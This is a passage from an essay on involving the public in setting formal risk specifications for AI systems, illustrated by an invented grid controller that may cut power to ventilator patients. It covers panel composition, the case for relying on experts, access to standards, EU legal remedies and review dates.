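None of these attempts asked ordinary people to write temporal logic, and studies of people misreading formulas suggest that doing so would be a bad idea. Under a more practical proposal, the public decides which harms count and how much risk is acceptable, experts turn these decisions into a formula, and the public checks the formula through concrete scenarios.

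Suppose the grid company tries this with a panel of residents. They decide that the harm to prevent is a patient's machine stopping because the power is off, and that each patient's risk of this should be at most 1 in 10,000 a year. The engineer knows that the batteries last four hours and writes, for each patient i:

`P<=0.0001 [ F<=8760 outage_i > 4 ]`

Here `outage_i` is the length in hours of the patient's current power cut. The formula looks right, and the panel would probably approve it if the engineer explained it in English. The engineer instead shows them an evening on which the controller cuts a patient's power for three hours, restores it for ten minutes and cuts it for another three. Neither cut exceeds four hours, so the rule counts no harm. A patient on the panel points out that ten minutes barely recharges the battery, so her ventilator would stop about an hour into the second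 cut. The engineer then writes:

`P<=0.0001 [ F<=8760 (off_i & battery_i = 0) ]`

The patient corrected a formal specification without reading it. She also knew something about the equipment that the engineer had not considered. Such knowledge is the best reason to include affected people, even if we care only about getting the rule right.

This depends on somebody finding an evening that reveals the mistake. If the mistake matters on one evening in 200 and the panel looks at 50 evenings chosen at random, the panel has a 78% chance of missing it. Software therefore has to search for such evenings. The panel should also be able to propose its own scenarios, because the engineer's software can only search a world model that the engineer built.

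Scenarios are much less useful for checking the threshold. The panel can't judge from watching one bad evening whether such evenings should happen once a year or once a century. It helps to tell the panel that the limit allows two of 20,000 patients a year to lose power with an empty battery. The panel also needs to know what a stricter limit would cost and what the grid was like before the controller.

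The public therefore needs to be consulted more than once. If the panel chooses a limit before anybody has designed a controller, it may choose one that no controller can meet, but if it waits until the design is finished, the company can say that a stricter limit would be too expensive. *Bounding the Black Box* calls for fixing the acceptable failure rate before certification, and compares this with IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems under which engineers fix the required level of safety before they design the system. The panel could set a provisional limit, hear what it would cost, and then set a final one before anyone tests the controller. The company should publish both limits so that others can see how much the panel changed its limit after hearing the cost estimates.

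#### Who sits on the panel

Companies usually aim for a sample that resembles the population, but such a sample may miss the people at greatest risk. In the invented region, 2% of people depend on medical equipment. A random panel of 40 residents would include none of them about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). A survey of 1,000 would include about 20, too few to change the average much. To include patients reliably, the grid company would have to reserve places for them, and the panel would then no longer be a simple cross-section of the public. Some patients also couldn't attend a weekend meeting in a hotel, so the company might have to bring the meeting to them.

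The Anthropic exercise was open only to Americans, and the organisers looked for people somewhat familiar with generative AI. That probably improved the discussion, but it left out people who knew little about the technology and might still be affected by it.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a trade-off between scale and quality. Referendums and online consultations reach more people than small-group discussions, but with less depth. AI might reduce this trade-off by summarising large discussions, although Carnegie warns of biased summaries and of private companies owning the infrastructure. For the grid, a small panel could work on the formula while a larger survey checks whether the region's other patients agree with it.

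Discussion doesn't give everyone equal influence either. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that it favours people who already know how to sound reasonable. She cited research on American juries, which tended to choose well-educated white men with high incomes as their leaders. On a panel with a patient and three retired engineers, the engineers could easily end up leading the discussion. Separate meetings for patients, or a good moderator, would help.

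#### Why not leave it to the experts?

Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, made a strong case for relying on experts in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a dispute over further cleanup of a toxic waste site that was already mostly clean. Spending another $9.3 million would have made the soil safe for children to eat in small amounts on 245 days a year instead of 70, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer blamed such results on a circle of public fear, political reaction and uncertain science, and wanted a small group of experienced officials to set priorities across many risks.

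A panel that considers only the grid could make the same mistake. Suppose halving the risk to patients would cost £10 million a year and prevent one loss of power. The company could instead spend £10 million once to give each of the 20,000 patients a £500 battery, which might protect them far better. A panel of residents might never hear of this option unless an expert brings it up.

But an expert can propose the batteries without choosing between batteries and lower bills. Breyer's argument is strongest when people want the same thing and are mistaken about how to get it. In the swamp case, hardly anyone who knew the facts would have defended the spending, and the officials who asked for it were professionals. His argument gives less support to letting experts decide how much the whole region should pay to protect 2% of its people.

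Evidence from Texas also suggests that ordinary electricity customers can handle such questions. From 1996 to 1998, the state's power companies held eight deliberative polls, in which random samples of customers read briefing papers, met for a weekend and questioned specialists. James Fishkin, who developed the method, reports in *When the People Speak* (2009) that the share willing to pay slightly more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies used the results in their plans, while regulators and engineers still decided how to build the system. The customers weren't choosing a risk of death, and people may be more generous at a public meeting than when they pay the bill. Still, the 32-point increase is a reason not to base a risk limit on a quick survey.

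Cost is a more serious obstacle. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over several weekends in 2020, cost about £500,000. A grid company might pay that for a controller that will run for 20 years, but nobody will pay it for each of the thousands of specifications that AI agents may soon produce. One panel could set limits for a class of systems, such as everything that can interrupt power to a home, and a regulator could apply those limits to each new specification. ARIA's £3.4 million was less than 6% of its £59 million programme, so a funder that expects specifications to matter this much could afford to spend more on deciding who writes them.

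### Challenging a specification after adoption

Even a well-chosen panel will miss something, and it won't include many of the people who later depend on the grid. Suppose a woman comes home with a ventilator two years after the controller goes into service, and it stops during a power cut. To challenge the rule, she needs to know what it is, who chose it and why, and she needs someone with the authority to change it.

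**Authorship and version history.** ARIA's planned tools would keep every version of a model or specification, including abandoned ones. If two people's changes conflicted, the software would identify the requirement that the combination breaks. A history like this could show the woman that somebody had once proposed counting battery charge and somebody else had removed it. The software can't supply the reason for a change, so whoever makes the change has to write it down. *Bounding the Black Box* would make the failure rate and its justification part of the certification record, which affected people could dispute.

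For AI, version histories now exist mainly for documents in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes successive versions of its Model Spec, and Anthropic lists the changes to its safety policy. A company that uses a formal specification inside a product generally doesn't have to publish it or name the engineer or panel that chose its numbers. Naming an engineer could expose that person to abuse for a decision management made, so it would be fairer to name the person or body who approved each choice.

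**Access to standards.** Most technical standards are copyrighted, and readers have to buy them. Two non-profit organisations asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed those commercial interests.

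The judgment will help people who want to read the European AI standards, but it concerns requests to EU institutions for harmonised standards, so it doesn't give access to every draft or international standard. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have also sued the Commission over access to standards that contain their material. Even with free access, the woman could read only the general standard. If that standard requires the grid company to choose a risk limit, the text won't include the limit the company chose. The company's formula would be in technical documentation that the AI Act requires it to keep for the authorities, not for the public.

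A copy of the formula wouldn't be enough for most people anyway. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitled her to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A complex mathematical formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might. This is similar to the panel's use of concrete scenarios, except that the scenario comes from the complainant's own circumstances.

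Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation when a decision made with a high-risk system significantly affects them. But it exempts critical infrastructure, including systems that manage the electricity supply. A patient whose power an AI system cuts therefore could not ask for an explanation under it, although a job applicant whom an AI system rejects could. The exemption may be there to protect security or because infrastructure decisions often affect whole areas instead of individuals. But here the company holds a register of the people a cut could kill. It could tell them which rule applied and what would have kept their power on, and it wouldn't have to publish a map of the grid's weak points to do so.

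An appeal can challenge one decision or the rule behind it, and a patient may need to do both. If the controller cut off her power because her name was missing from the register, correcting the register solves her problem, but it does not help the next patient if the rule permits too many power losses. Anyone who thinks somebody has broken the AI Act may complain to the authority that supervises the product. This right formally covers AI systems in general, but a complaint that a company chose too high a risk limit may fail because the Act does not set one.

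Challenging a standard itself is harder. EU member states and the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard doesn't meet the legal requirements, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict the standard's legal effect. A patients' group has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object.

Courts can sometimes stop an entire system. In 2020, civil-society groups and a trade union won a Dutch court case against SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. The government had not disclosed how the risk model worked, and the court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could adequately check the system. The claimants won without reading the model, but they needed lawyers, several years and a human right that applied. A court would be poorly suited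 to deciding whether a risk should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

European standards bodies normally review a standard within five years. Developers of AI models revise their own policies much more often, at times they choose. Neither practice gives affected people a date on which someone must listen to them. For the grid, five years would be too long to wait if the batteries failed in the cold of the first winter, so the specification should also name events that force an earlier review. These could include a patient's death, a new version of the controller, or a large increase in the number of people who depend on electricity at home.

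If the specification expires at the review date unless a new panel renews it, the company has to show that the limit is still acceptable. Otherwise it stays in force until patients organise, find experts and show that the limit is wrong. Expiry could be dangerous if it left the grid with no controller, so the specification would have to name a fallback, such as a return to human operators or a stricter temporary limit. The panel should choose that fallback when it first approves the specification, because the company may have let the human operators go by the review date.
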